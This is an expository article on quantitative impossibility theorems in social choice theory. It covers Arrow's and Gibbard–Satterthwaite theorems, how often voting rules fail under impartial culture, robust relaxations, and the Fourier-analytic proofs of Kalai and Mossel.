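# Quantitative impossibility theorems and when approximate relaxations fail to help

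## Two impossibility theorems and the question of rare failures

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known results are impossibility theorems, which show that no method of deciding meets a certain list of reasonable requirements in every case. Arrow's theorem is about ranking a set of options, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about picking a single winner. The options may be election candidates, public projects, or web pages that several search engines have each ranked.

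A natural response to such a theorem is to replace its requirements with weaker ones, which is called a relaxation. For instance, a method might only have to meet the original requirements in almost all cases. Quantitative impossibility theorems address this particular relaxation by showing that a method fails at a rate above some definite minimum unless it closely resembles one of a few useless methods, such as letting one person decide everything.

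### The Condorcet cycle and Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with an example, dating back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, of the trouble that can arise with three voters and three options. Here "a b c" means the ranking with a first and c last.

- Voter 1 ranks a b c.
- Voter 2 ranks b c a.
- Voter 3 ranks c a b.

The group now decides between each pair of options by majority vote. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The group therefore has no best option, because whichever one it picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

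Earlier writers had mostly studied voting methods one at a time. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead wrote down properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. We need a few definitions to state his answer, which he published in 1951.

A profile is the list of rankings that all the voters submit in one election. An aggregation rule is a function from profiles to a collective output, which in Arrow's setting is a verdict on every pair of options. The rule is transitive if its verdicts never form a cycle. It satisfies unanimity if it puts a over b whenever every voter does. It is a dictatorship if one fixed voter determines the output, whatever the others submit. Arrow allowed ties, which gives each voter 13 possible orderings of three options. The work on rare failures mostly excludes ties, which leaves six, and the same convention applies here.

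The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is less obvious. It requires the collective verdict between two options to depend only on how the voters rank those two. Pairwise majority voting satisfies it by construction, but the Borda count violates it. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. At Condorcet's profile every option gets three points, and if ties go to the earlier letter, a finishes above c. Suppose the three voters change their rankings by moving only b, and submit b a c, c a b and b c a. Each of them still ranks a and c as before, but a now has two points, b has four and c has three, so c finishes above a.

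So majority voting satisfies IIA and unanimity but produces cycles, while the Borda count avoids cycles but violates IIA. Arrow's theorem is that every rule has some defect of this sort:

> Suppose there are at least three options and voters may submit any ranking. If an aggregation rule satisfies IIA and unanimity and is not a dictatorship, then its verdicts form a cycle at some profile.

Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, gives a short proof using a 1980 idea of Salvador Barberà's. Under IIA, the rule decides each pair by a separate vote. A voter is pivotal for a pair if, for some combination of the others' votes on that pair, this voter's choice decides the outcome. By unanimity, either alternative in a pair can win, so each pair has at least one pivotal voter.

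Suppose that voter 1 is pivotal for a against b and a different voter, voter 2, is pivotal for b against c. Fix the votes of everyone except voter 1 on a against b so that voter 1 decides that pair, and the votes of everyone except voter 2 on b against c so that voter 2 decides that pair. Let voter 1 rank c at the top or bottom, whichever matches their fixed vote on b against c. Let every other voter rank a at the top or bottom, whichever matches their fixed vote on a against b. These placements fix every vote on c against a, and therefore the outcome for that pair. Voter 1 can still swap a and b, and voter 2 can still swap b and c, without changing a vote on any other pair. If the outcome is c over a, the two voters can produce a over b and b over c. If it is a over c, they can produce b over a and c over b. Either way, the collective preference is a cycle even though every individual ranking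 is coherent.

It follows that a rule without cycles has the same single pivotal voter for every pair. By unanimity, the verdicts agree with that voter's ranking, so that voter is a dictator. For any other rule, the argument gives one profile with a cycle but doesn't determine how many more there are.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Often a group needs only a winner, and then honest voting is a bigger concern than cycles. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that uses plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes honestly, each option gets one first place and the tie goes to a, voter 3's least preferred option. If voter 3 misreports by ranking b first, b wins with two votes, an outcome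 voter 3 prefers to a.

A profile is manipulable if some voter can get a winner they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ranking stays the same. A rule is strategyproof if it has no manipulable profiles. Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of tactical voting, though not everyone objects to a little of it. Voters may abandon an option that most of them like because each expects the others to abandon it, and well-informed voters gain an advantage over the rest.

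> An aggregation rule has a manipulable profile if it picks one winner without using chance, can pick any of at least three options, and is not a dictatorship.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a more general theorem about games, confirming a conjecture that no voting system could preclude strategic voting. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, note that both exceptions in the statement are strategyproof. A voter whose favourite always wins has no reason to lie, and nobody else can gain by lying. Majority voting between two options is also strategyproof, since the only way to lie is to vote for the option one likes less.

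### One bad profile out of 6^n

Both theorems have the same gap. The conclusion in each is that a bad profile exists, and one is enough.

With three options, each voter has six possible rankings, so n voters have 6^n possible profiles, which is 216 for three voters and 60,466,176 for ten. If every profile is equally likely, Arrow's theorem implies only that the failure rate is at least 6^(−n), or about one election in 60 million for ten voters. With k options the bound is (k!)^(−n), which is about one in 63 trillion for four options and ten voters. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, concedes that if cycles were this rare, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, likewise raise the possibility that manipulation is so rare that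 a society could neglect it.

Majority voting is far above this floor. With three voters, it produces a cycle exactly when they submit, in any order, either the three rankings in Condorcet's example or the reversals of those rankings. This happens in 12 of the 216 profiles, or one in 18. But another rule might do much better.

Some non-dictatorial rules can be manipulated at only a few profiles. Maus, Peters and Storcken, in *Minimal Manipulability of Social Choice Functions*, looked for the rules with the fewest manipulable profiles among non-dictatorial rules under which every option can win. With three options and n ≥ 3 voters, the minimum is n profiles, and exactly six rules reach it, one for each ranking of the options. Under the rule for the ranking a b c, option a wins if every voter submits a b c. Otherwise, b wins if every voter prefers b to c, and c wins in all other cases.

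The only voter who can gain by lying under this rule is one who ranks a c b when all the others submit a b c. Voting honestly elects c, but submitting a b c elects a, which that voter prefers. There are n such profiles, one for each voter, so with ten voters the rule is manipulable at about one in six million profiles. It has no dictator and treats all voters alike. It is also absurd, because with ten voters c wins at 1,023 of every 1,024 profiles, including the one where all ten rank a first, c second and b last.

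Other rules with very few manipulable profiles have similar faults. Maus and his co-authors describe "almost dictatorial" rules, which elect one fixed voter's favourite at every profile except one, where the winner is an option that everybody else prefers to that favourite. With three options, such a rule has 2n − 1 manipulable profiles, or 19 for ten voters. In *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability*, Maus, Peters and Storcken study a rule that has some real use, for instance in the Council of the European Union. A fixed option, the status quo, wins unless all the voters put the same other option first. By their formula, the manipulable share with three options is n/3^n, about one profile in 5,900 for ten voters, and it falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. They think the rule is too rigid for most elections, which seems right because a single voter can block any change.

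A low failure rate is therefore easy to get if the votes hardly ever matter, or if only one person's vote does. But could a good rule fail that rarely, one under which no single voter nearly always decides and at least three options have a real chance of winning? For manipulation, Mossel and Rácz ask whether the probability is exponentially small or non-negligible. Under Arrow's conditions, the failure rate of such a rule stays above a bound that does not depend on the number of voters. For manipulation, the bound shrinks as the number of voters grows, but only polynomially.

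### Impartial culture

A rule's failure rate depends on how likely each profile is, and no result of this kind could hold for every distribution. Friedgut and colleagues observe that, for any rule with some non-manipulable profiles, there could be a population whose votes always form one of those profiles. The rule would then never fail, however badly it does on other profiles.

The usual starting point is impartial culture, under which each voter draws a ranking independently and every ranking is equally likely. With three options, each profile then has probability 6^(−n). The violation rate of a requirement is the probability that it fails under a stated distribution of inputs, so under impartial culture it equals the share of profiles at which the requirement fails. The count in the previous section relied on this. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human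 Preferences* (2025) traces impartial culture to Guilbaud (1952) and describes it as one of the most widely used assumptions in the field. Part of its appeal is that it treats all options alike and all voters alike, so a low failure rate cannot come from a population chosen to suit the rule.

Impartial culture is not a realistic description of an electorate, because it assumes that each voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, call the model "highly unrealistic" and were a bit worried to find that 16.2% of the papers in their survey with experiments on ranked ballots used no other model. Impartial culture also overstates how often majorities cycle. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. *Which Voting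 Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) recounts that, under impartial culture, the chance of having no Condorcet winner tends to a positive limit as the electorate grows. By contrast, *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States.

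## What it means to satisfy an axiom approximately

A rule can "almost" satisfy a requirement in at least three senses. It may violate the requirement at few profiles, it may violate it by only a small amount, or it may give the same output at nearly every profile as a rule that satisfies the requirement exactly. An impossibility theorem can hold under one of these relaxations and not another.

### Rare failures, small failures and nearby rules

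The violation rate depends on the distribution of profiles and, for some requirements, on which profiles one counts. Suppose a rule returns the ranking a b c whatever the voters submit. It violates unanimity whenever every voter wants the same pair reversed. Under impartial culture with ten voters, this happens at 0.29% of profiles, so the rule satisfies unanimity at 99.7% of all profiles. But unanimity applies only where all ten voters agree about some pair, which happens at 0.58% of profiles, and the rule fails at about half of those. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) use the stricter measure to evaluate neural networks trained as voting rules, dividing the number of sampled profiles at which an axiom holds by the number at which it applies.

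IIA raises a different difficulty because it compares two profiles. Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, draws a profile at random and then redraws each voter's opinions while holding fixed their vote on one question. For rankings, that question is which of two options is better. The violation rate for that pair is the probability that the redraw changes the collective verdict on it.

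Measuring how nearly a rule satisfies an axiom requires a scale. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, propose one for IIA. They remove a candidate, run the rule again, and count the swaps of adjacent candidates needed to turn the old ranking, with that candidate deleted, into the new one. Averaging over candidates gives a score from 0 (every removal completely reverses the ranking of the others) to 1 (no removal changes anything). For a 2022 council election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, the Borda count scores 0.93 and plurality voting 0.80. Under plurality, removing a candidate therefore causes, on average, a fifth of the swaps that a complete reversal would take. For manipulation, the natural scale is how much a voter gains by lying, which requires numbers for how much the voter likes each option. A rule that lets many voters gain a little is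 very different from one that lets a few voters gain a lot at rare profiles.

Finally, one can compare whole rules by the probability that their outputs differ at a random profile. This distance also depends on the distribution over profiles. A rule is ε-far from a family of rules if putting it in the family requires changing its output on at least a share ε of profiles.

Nehama shows that, for a single requirement, a low violation rate is nearly equivalent to a short distance from a rule that satisfies the requirement exactly. If a rule cycles at 1% of profiles, replacing its output at those profiles with any ranking gives a rule at distance 1% that never cycles. If a rule violates IIA on some pair at a low rate, then some rule within twice that distance satisfies IIA on that pair. Satisfying both requirements at once is harder, because changing a rule to satisfy one can make it violate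 the other.

A function can then violate an axiom only rarely without being close to any function that always satisfies it. Alekseev and Filmus (2025) give an example in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* that one can picture as a large committee voting on three yes-or-no questions. Each member answers the first two freely, and answers no to the third exactly when they answered yes to both of the first two. The committee must use the same function to combine its members' answers on each question, and only dictatorships always produce consistent results.

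Another rule gives two fixed members a special role. If at most 60% of the committee votes yes on a question, the collective answer is yes only if both of these members vote yes. If more than 60% vote yes, it is yes if at least one of them does. When members answer the first two questions at random, about half say yes to each, and about three quarters say yes to the third. A large committee therefore almost always needs both members' support on the first two questions and only one member's on the third. The collective answers are then consistent, because the third is no exactly when both members said yes to both of the first two. The probability of inconsistency approaches zero as the committee grows, yet the function is not close to any dictatorship.

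This example depends on requiring the same function for all three questions. Alekseev and Filmus prove that when each question may have its own function, an almost consistent rule on yes-or-no questions is always close to a fully consistent one.

### Which requirement gives way

Most quantitative work on Arrow's theorem keeps IIA exact and allows occasional cycles. *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) instead requires rules to always produce a ranking and relaxes a variant of IIA, under which an option's place in the collective ranking depends only on the place each voter gives it. Falik and Friedgut prove that a rule with few enough violations of this variant is close either to a constant rule or to one that takes a single voter's ranking and rearranges the positions in a fixed way. They find it more satisfying to relax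 this requirement because it seems slightly less natural than coherence or unanimity.

The choice of which condition to relax determines which rules are candidates. Majority voting could escape Arrow's theorem only if it rarely produced cycles, and the Borda count only if it rarely violated IIA. Anyone who claims that Arrow's conditions hold in 99% of cases should therefore specify which condition fails in the remaining 1% and whether the others hold everywhere.

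How violations are added up also matters. Falik and Friedgut test one voter at a time and sum the failure probabilities over all voters and options. With a hundred voters, the average failure probability per voter can therefore be at most a hundredth of the total they allow.

### A fixed order that only unanimous voters can change

Suppose we require IIA, unanimity and non-dictatorship to hold exactly, and ask only that cycles be rare. The following rule then seems to get around Arrow's theorem. It starts with the fixed order a, b, c and ranks each pair in that order unless every voter prefers the reverse.

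The rule satisfies IIA because it decides each pair from the votes on that pair alone. It satisfies unanimity because it keeps the fixed order on a pair when all voters agree with that order and reverses it when they all disagree. With two or more voters, nobody is a dictator, because a voter who disagrees with the fixed order on a pair cannot reverse it unless everyone else disagrees too.

The last step is to count the cycles. One conceivable cycle has b over a, c over b and a over c. The first two verdicts go against the fixed order, so every voter must rank b above a and c above b. Every voter then also ranks c above a, so the rule puts c over a rather than a over c, and this cycle never occurs.

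The other has a over b, b over c and c over a. It requires every voter to prefer c to a, at least one to prefer a to b, and at least one to prefer b to c. Only the rankings b c a, c b a and c a b place c above a. Of these, only c a b places a above b, and only b c a places b above c. A profile therefore produces a cycle exactly when every voter has one of these three rankings and both b c a and c a b appear.

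There are 3^n profiles that use only the three rankings. Of these, 2^n lack b c a, another 2^n lack c a b, and one profile, where everybody submits c b a, lacks both and so belongs to both groups. This leaves 3^n − 2·2^n + 1 profiles with a cycle. Dividing by the total of 6^n gives the violation rate under impartial culture:

P(cycle) = 2^(−n) − 2·3^(−n) + 6^(−n)

For two voters the rate is 1/18, because the only bad profiles are the two in which one voter submits b c a and the other c a b. For three voters it is also 1/18, the same as for majority voting. As the number of voters grows, the rate for majority voting tends to a positive limit, whereas this one roughly halves with each additional voter once there are more than a few.

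| Voters | Profiles with a cycle | Profiles where the output is a b c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.094% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 99.9997% |

The last column shows that this rule rarely produces cycles because it hardly ever uses the votes. The output differs from a b c only if all the voters want the same pair reversed, which has probability 3·2^(−n) − 2·3^(−n). With ten voters, the output is a b c at 99.7% of profiles. When the voters do change the output, the result is a cycle about a third of the time.

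### Why exact unanimity is too weak

Unanimity was meant to exclude voting rules that disregard the voters. But a rule can satisfy it at every profile and still disregard them almost always, because large groups seldom agree on anything. Sana and colleagues observe that unanimity has no bearing on the result of most real elections.

They therefore replace it with a score that also covers cases where voters disagree. The score is the share of voters who agree with the collective ranking divided by the share who disagree, capped at 1, on the pair where the fewest voters agree. Suppose nine of ten voters submit c b a and the tenth submits a b c. The fixed-order rule returns a b c, which goes against nine voters on every pair. This does not violate unanimity, but the score is only 1/9.

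Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, also notes that almost constant rules can have a cycle probability of order 2^(−n), and then gives a rule with a lower one. It puts b above a unless everyone prefers a to b, puts b above c unless everyone prefers c to b, and decides between a and c by majority vote. The cycle probability is at most 0.471^n for an odd number of voters. With eleven voters it is 0.011%, against 0.048% for the fixed-order rule. Keller conjectures that no rule under Arrow's conditions cycles less often. The whole ranking is not close to constant, because the majority decides between a and c, but the other two pairs are nearly fixed, with b almost always first.

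These examples limit how strong any quantitative version of Arrow's theorem can be. If the theorem assumes only IIA, exact unanimity and the absence of a dictator, its lower bound on the cycle probability must shrink exponentially with the number of voters. Strengthening "no dictator" to "far from every dictatorship" doesn't remove this limit, because the fixed-order rule is already far from every dictatorship.

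Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, finds the same obstacle in another setting, where voters sort objects into categories and no category may end up empty. Consider a rule that puts each object in the category the voters chose if they all agree, and otherwise in a category fixed for that object in advance, with every category assigned to at least one object. This rule is unanimous, almost never leaves a category empty, and is not close to any dictatorship. Filmus points out that the same problem arises for Arrow's theorem.

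The remedy is to replace unanimity with a condition on typical profiles, namely that the rule is not nearly constant. For rankings, this means that each option in a pair must finish above the other with probability at least ε. The fixed-order rule fails this condition because, with ten voters, b finishes above a in only one profile in 1,024. Keller's rule fails it on both pairs that involve b. Majority voting with an odd number of voters passes easily, since each option wins half the time. The new condition is weaker than unanimity in one respect, because a rule that always reverses the majority's preference would also pass.

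### Robust impossibility and genuine escape

A degenerate rule meets the requirements exactly but is useless. Without unanimity, Arrow's remaining requirements are IIA and the absence of cycles. A dictatorship satisfies both, as does a rule that always returns the same ranking, or one that always puts b first and lets a majority decide between the other two alternatives. Keller's example resembles the last of these rules.

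An exact impossibility theorem says that only degenerate rules never fail. The robust version extends this to rules that seldom fail:

An impossibility is robust if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every number of voters n, any rule with a violation rate below δ is within distance ε of a degenerate rule.

The violation rate measures how often the rule fails the relaxed requirement, and the rule must satisfy the others exactly. If such a rule is at least ε-far from every degenerate rule, it must violate the relaxed requirement with probability at least δ.

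δ may depend on ε but not on n. If δ could depend on n in any way, the statement would follow immediately from the exact theorem. For three options, one could take δ = 6^(−n), because a rule that fails less often than that never fails.

Filmus's classification theorem has the robust form. It covers rules that leave a category empty with probability at most δ and are ε-far from constant on each object. Except when there are two objects and two categories, the output of such a rule nearly always matches one voter's classification, possibly with the categories relabelled. The value of δ depends on ε, the numbers of objects and categories, and the distribution of opinions, but not on the number of voters.

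Some results give a δ that shrinks as the number of voters n grows, but not exponentially fast. Nehama studies committees that vote on two premises and on a conclusion that is true exactly when both premises are. The degenerate rules include oligarchies, under which the answer to every question is yes if and only if all the members of some fixed group say yes. Nehama's δ is proportional to 1/n², so going from ten voters to a thousand makes it 10,000 times smaller. This is still a much stronger guarantee than an exponentially small δ, and it may be enough for a small committee. But it doesn't rule out a family of rules, one for each committee size, that stay far from every degenerate rule while their failure rate falls to zero. A δ that does not depend on n rules out any such family, and Filmus reports that later work obtained one for the same problem.

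A δ that doesn't depend on n can still be tiny, though. A robust theorem could permit failure rates of one in a billion, and it would then have little practical force. Some theorems called "quantitative" also aren't robust. The "Quantitative Arrow's Theorem" of Sana and colleagues assumes a perfect IIA score and a positive unanimity score at every profile. Those assumptions are equivalent to exact IIA and exact unanimity, so the theorem restates Arrow's result in terms of the scores and doesn't cover rules that fall slightly short.

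A relaxation offers an escape from an impossibility theorem if some rule meets the weaker requirement, is not close to any degenerate rule, and still does what people wanted it to do. A robust impossibility theorem rules out escape by allowing rare failures under the distribution it assumes. It does not cover relaxations that weaken a different requirement, allow small failures everywhere, or measure failures after adding random noise to inputs chosen by an adversary.

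A rule can also be far from the degenerate rules without offering a satisfactory escape from the impossibility. Ranking the options from lowest to highest Borda score, with some way to break ties, never produces a cycle. With many voters, this rule is far from every dictatorship and every fixed ranking, but it puts the group's least popular option at the top.

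## The quantitative Arrow theorem

Arrow's theorem has a robust version that requires IIA to hold exactly but allows rare cycles. Gil Kalai proved it in 2002 for rules that don't favour any option. Elchanan Mossel removed that restriction in 2009, and Nathan Keller then found almost exactly how the minimum cycle probability depends on a rule's distance from the rules that never produce cycles. All three results assume impartial culture. Kalai's case has the shortest proof and gives the most useful numbers.

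### A formula for the probability of a cycle

A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike. With three options and IIA, a neutral rule applies the same function f to the votes on every pair. Let x, y and z be the lists of votes on a against b, b against c, and c against a. Each vote is +1 if it favors the first option in the pair and −1 if it favors the second. The verdicts f(x), f(y) and f(z) form a cycle exactly when all three are equal. Neutrality also makes f odd, meaning that reversing every vote reverses the verdict.

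The six possible rankings look like this:

| Ranking | a against b | b against c | c against a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| a c b | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| b a c | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| b c a | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| c a b | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| c b a | −1 | −1 | +1 |

No row has three equal entries, because no voter's own preferences form a cycle.

If p, q and r are each +1 or −1, then (1 + pq + qr + rp)/4 equals 1 when they are all the same and 0 otherwise. Putting the three verdicts into this expression and averaging over all profiles gives the probability of a cycle. The three products have the same average, so

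P(cycle) = 1/4 + (3/4) · E[f(x)f(y)],

where E stands for the average. The problem is now to find how strongly the verdict on a against b is correlated with the verdict on b against c. For a single voter this is easy. The first two entries agree in two rows of the table and differ in four, so their product averages −1/3.

We can write f as a polynomial in the votes. Three-voter majority, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The polynomial has one coefficient f̂(S) for each set S of voters, which multiplies the product of the votes in S. This coefficient equals the average of f(x) times that product. When S contains a single voter, f̂(S) is therefore the probability that the verdict matches their vote minus the probability that it doesn't. *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2008) calls f̂(S)² the Fourier weight of f on S. The weights add up to 1 because f(x)²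 is always 1.

Now multiply the polynomial for f(x) by the one for f(y) and take the average. A term that combines a set S with a different set T averages zero, because some voter contributes only one vote to it, and that vote is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A term that combines S with itself contributes a factor of −1/3 for each member of S. This gives the formula that Kalai (2002) published in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*:

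P(cycle) = 1/4 + (3/4) · Σ (−1/3)^|S| · f̂(S)²

Here |S| is the number of voters in S, and the sum runs over all sets of voters. A dictatorship has all its weight on one voter, so the formula gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Three-voter majority has weight 1/4 on each voter and 1/4 on the set of all three. The sum is (3/4)(−1/3) + (1/4)(−1/27) = −7/27, and the cycle probability is 1/4 − 7/36 = 1/18, which matches the 12 profiles out of 216 counted earlier.

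An odd function has no weight on sets of even size, so every term in the sum is zero or negative. A neutral rule therefore produces a cycle at no more than a quarter of profiles. Keller proved the same bound for rules that may use a different function for each pair, provided each option in a pair wins half the time and extra votes for an option never hurt it.

The formula also gives a lower bound. Let W1 be the total weight on single voters. That weight lowers the cycle probability by W1/4. The remaining weight, 1 − W1, is on sets of three or more voters, and it lowers the probability by at most (1 − W1)/36. Hence

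P(cycle) ≥ 1/4 − W1/4 − (1 − W1)/36 = (2/9)(1 − W1).

Three-voter majority meets this bound exactly, since all its remaining weight is on a set of three voters. A rule that rarely produces cycles must have nearly all its weight on single voters.

### Why the verdict must follow one voter

If W1 is exactly 1, all the weight on single voters falls on one voter. In that case f is a weighted sum of the votes, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, which always equals 1 or −1. If two of the coefficients were non-zero, changing those two votes would produce at least three different values. So f either copies one voter or always does the opposite. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis*, part of a library of computer-checked proofs, derives Arrow's theorem for neutral rules this way.

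Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Assaf Naor proved that if W1 is at least 1 − δ, then f differs from one voter's vote, or from its reverse, with probability at most a constant times δ. Mossel (2020) proves this in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, starting from the same weighted sum. The sum now only approximates f, but its square must still be close to 1 for most combinations of votes. The squared coefficients contribute almost 1 to this square, so the cross terms, such as 2c₁c₂x₁x₂, must nearly cancel most of the time.

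The hypercontractive inequality implies that they can do this only if their mean square is small. That mean square is four times the sum of cᵢ²cⱼ² over all pairs of voters, which is small only when a single coefficient accounts for nearly all the weight.

According to O'Donnell, the constant is about 1/2 when δ is small. A neutral rule that cycles with a small probability ε has W1 ≥ 1 − 4.5ε, so its result on each pair differs from one voter's vote, or from the reverse of that vote, with probability at most about 2.25ε.

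Suppose a committee's chair decides each pair unless all m other members vote the other way. This is the fixed-order rule from the previous section with the chair's ranking in place of the fixed order, so the same formula gives the cycle probability, with m in place of n. The other members overrule the chair on each pair with probability 2^(−m), so cycles become rare as m grows only because these members lose nearly all their power. With four other members, they overrule the chair on a given pair 6.25% of the time, and 3.9% of profiles produce a cycle. With nine, the figures are 0.195% and 0.185%.

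Kalai proved the theorem for all balanced rules on three options, meaning rules under which each option in every pair wins exactly half the time. A rule may use a different function for each pair. If it cycles with probability ε, all three functions are within a constant times ε of the same dictatorship. "Dictatorship" here includes rules that always reverse one voter's ranking, because the theorem does not assume unanimity.

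### Majority voting and other rules without powerful voters

For majority voting, W1 is 0.75 with three voters and 0.703 with five, and it tends to 2/π, or about 0.637, as the number of voters grows. Putting all the weights for five voters into Kalai's formula gives a cycle probability of 5/72, or 6.9%.

The central limit theorem gives the limit for large electorates. The majority margins on two pairs behave like normal variables with correlation −1/3, and the probability that two such variables have the same sign is known exactly. The cycle probability comes out as

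1 − 3·arccos(−1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.088.

About 91.2% of elections therefore have a Condorcet winner. Guilbaud stated this figure in 1952, and O'Donnell credits the first proof to Garman and Kamien.

Majority rule does much worse with more options. Mossel shows that with k options and a large electorate, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/k. The chance that all the pairwise majority verdicts fit into one ranking falls much faster, like exp(−ck^(5/3)) for some constant c.

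Kalai showed that, with three options, a neutral, symmetric rule gives a consistent ranking with probability at most about 0.919 in the limit of a large electorate. A rule is symmetric if, for any two voters, some relabelling of the electorate puts one in the other's place without changing the rule. This is a weak requirement, and an electoral college with equal-sized states meets it. Under a symmetric rule every voter has the same coefficient, which can't be larger in size than under majority, because no other rule matches the average voter's vote more often. In the limit, W1 is therefore at most 2/π, and the probability of a cycle is at least (2/9)(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.081. Small committees can exceed 0.919, since three-voter majority is consistent at 94.4% of profiles.

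The small gap between 0.919 and 0.912 arises because the bound puts all the remaining weight on sets of three, while majority also has weight on larger sets. The later Majority Is Stablest theorem, due to Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz, closes the gap for neutral rules in which every voter has little influence. A voter's influence on a pair is the probability that changing their vote changes the verdict when everyone votes at random. The theorem implies that such rules can't cycle appreciably less often than majority, so their minimum probability of a cycle is about 8.8%.

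### All the rules that never cycle

Rules that favour some options can avoid cycles without a dictator. Mossel lists every rule that satisfies IIA and never cycles when voters submit rankings without ties. Each such rule divides the options into groups and always puts the groups in the same order. If a group has two options, the votes on that pair may decide between them in any way. If it has three or more, the rule either copies one fixed voter's ranking of them or reverses it.

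With five options, for instance, a rule could always rank a and b above c, d and e, order a and b by majority vote, and let voter 7 rank the other three. Different groups may have different dictators.

With three options, this leaves only the degenerate rules described earlier: fixed rankings, dictatorships (including reversed ones), and rules that fix one option at the top or bottom and use the votes only to rank the other two.

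The pivotal-voter argument from the proof of Arrow's theorem explains why there are no others. If the votes matter on two pairs, the same voter must decide both, since otherwise a cycle occurs. Suppose the third pair is fixed, say with a always above c. The deciding voter can produce any combination of outcomes on the other two pairs, including b over a and c over b, which forms a cycle with a over c. So the votes matter either on all three pairs, in which case there is a dictator, or on at most one.

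### Mossel's theorem

Mossel proves that every rule with few enough cycles is close to one on this list:

> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the following holds for any number of voters and any number k of options. If a rule satisfies IIA and cycles on less than a fraction δ of profiles, then some rule that satisfies IIA and never cycles gives the same output on all but a fraction k²ε of profiles.

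The theorem holds with δ = exp(−C/ε^21), where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule, the number of voters or the number of options. A rule therefore cycles with probability at least δ if it is more than k²ε away from every dictatorship and ranks each option above each other option with probability at least k²ε. The second condition replaces unanimity, as described earlier. Mossel also extends the theorem to other populations of independent voters, and similar theorems hold for many consistency requirements besides the absence of cycles.

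The proof for three options sorts voting rules according to which voters are influential on which pairs of options. A voter is influential on a pair if their influence on it exceeds a small threshold η. There are three cases: two different voters are influential on two different pairs; at most one pair has any influential voters; or one voter is influential on two or three pairs and nobody else is influential on any.

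Suppose that voter 1 is influential on a against b and voter 2 on b against c, meaning that each is pivotal on that pair with probability above η. When both are pivotal at once, the argument for Arrow's theorem shows that at least one of the 36 combinations of their two rankings produces a cycle. The votes on the two pairs are correlated, so the two voters might rarely be pivotal together. Christer Borell's reverse hypercontractive inequality rules this out. It implies that if one event depends only on the votes on a against b, another depends only on the votes on b against c, and each has probability at least η, then both occur with probability at least η³, however many voters there are. The rule therefore produces a cycle with probability at least η³/36.

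When at most one pair has influential voters, Mossel uses a strong form of Majority Is Stablest to replace the rule with a simpler one that decides each pair by a quota, set so that each option wins as often as before. In a large electorate, the simpler rule depends only on three vote margins, which behave like normal variables with pairwise correlation −1/3. Applying reverse hypercontractivity to these variables shows that cycles have probability at least (ε/2)^18, unless some option finishes at the top, or at the bottom, with probability above 1 − ε. Since the replacement can't raise the cycle probability by much, the bound for the original rule is only slightly smaller.

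If a single voter is influential on several pairs, fixing that voter's ranking in each of the six possible ways gives six rules for the remaining voters. None of these voters is influential, so the result for vote margins applies to each rule. If any of the six rules cycles with at least the minimum probability, the original rule cycles with at least a sixth of that probability. Otherwise, for each ranking the voter might submit, some option is almost always at the top or almost always at the bottom. Replacing the nearly fixed outcomes with fixed ones then produces a rule on the list.

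δ is very small because the step to normal variables is accurate only if η is extremely small, roughly exp(−C/ε^21), and the case with two influential voters gives a bound proportional to η³. For more than three options, the proof applies the result to every set of three, which gives the factor k².

### Relaxing independence instead

The theorem requires exact IIA, so it does not apply directly to rules like the Borda count, which relax IIA. Mossel presents an argument by Noam Nisan that also covers this relaxation.

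Suppose a rule F always returns a ranking and violates IIA on each pair at a rate of at most η, measured by Nehama's redrawing test. Let G be the rule that orders each pair using only the votes on that pair, choosing the order F gives most often when the rest of each ranking is random. G satisfies IIA by construction and differs from F on at most a fraction k²η/2 of profiles. Since F never cycles, G can cycle only where the two differ. If η is small enough, Mossel's theorem then implies that G is close to a rule on the list, so F is close to that rule too.

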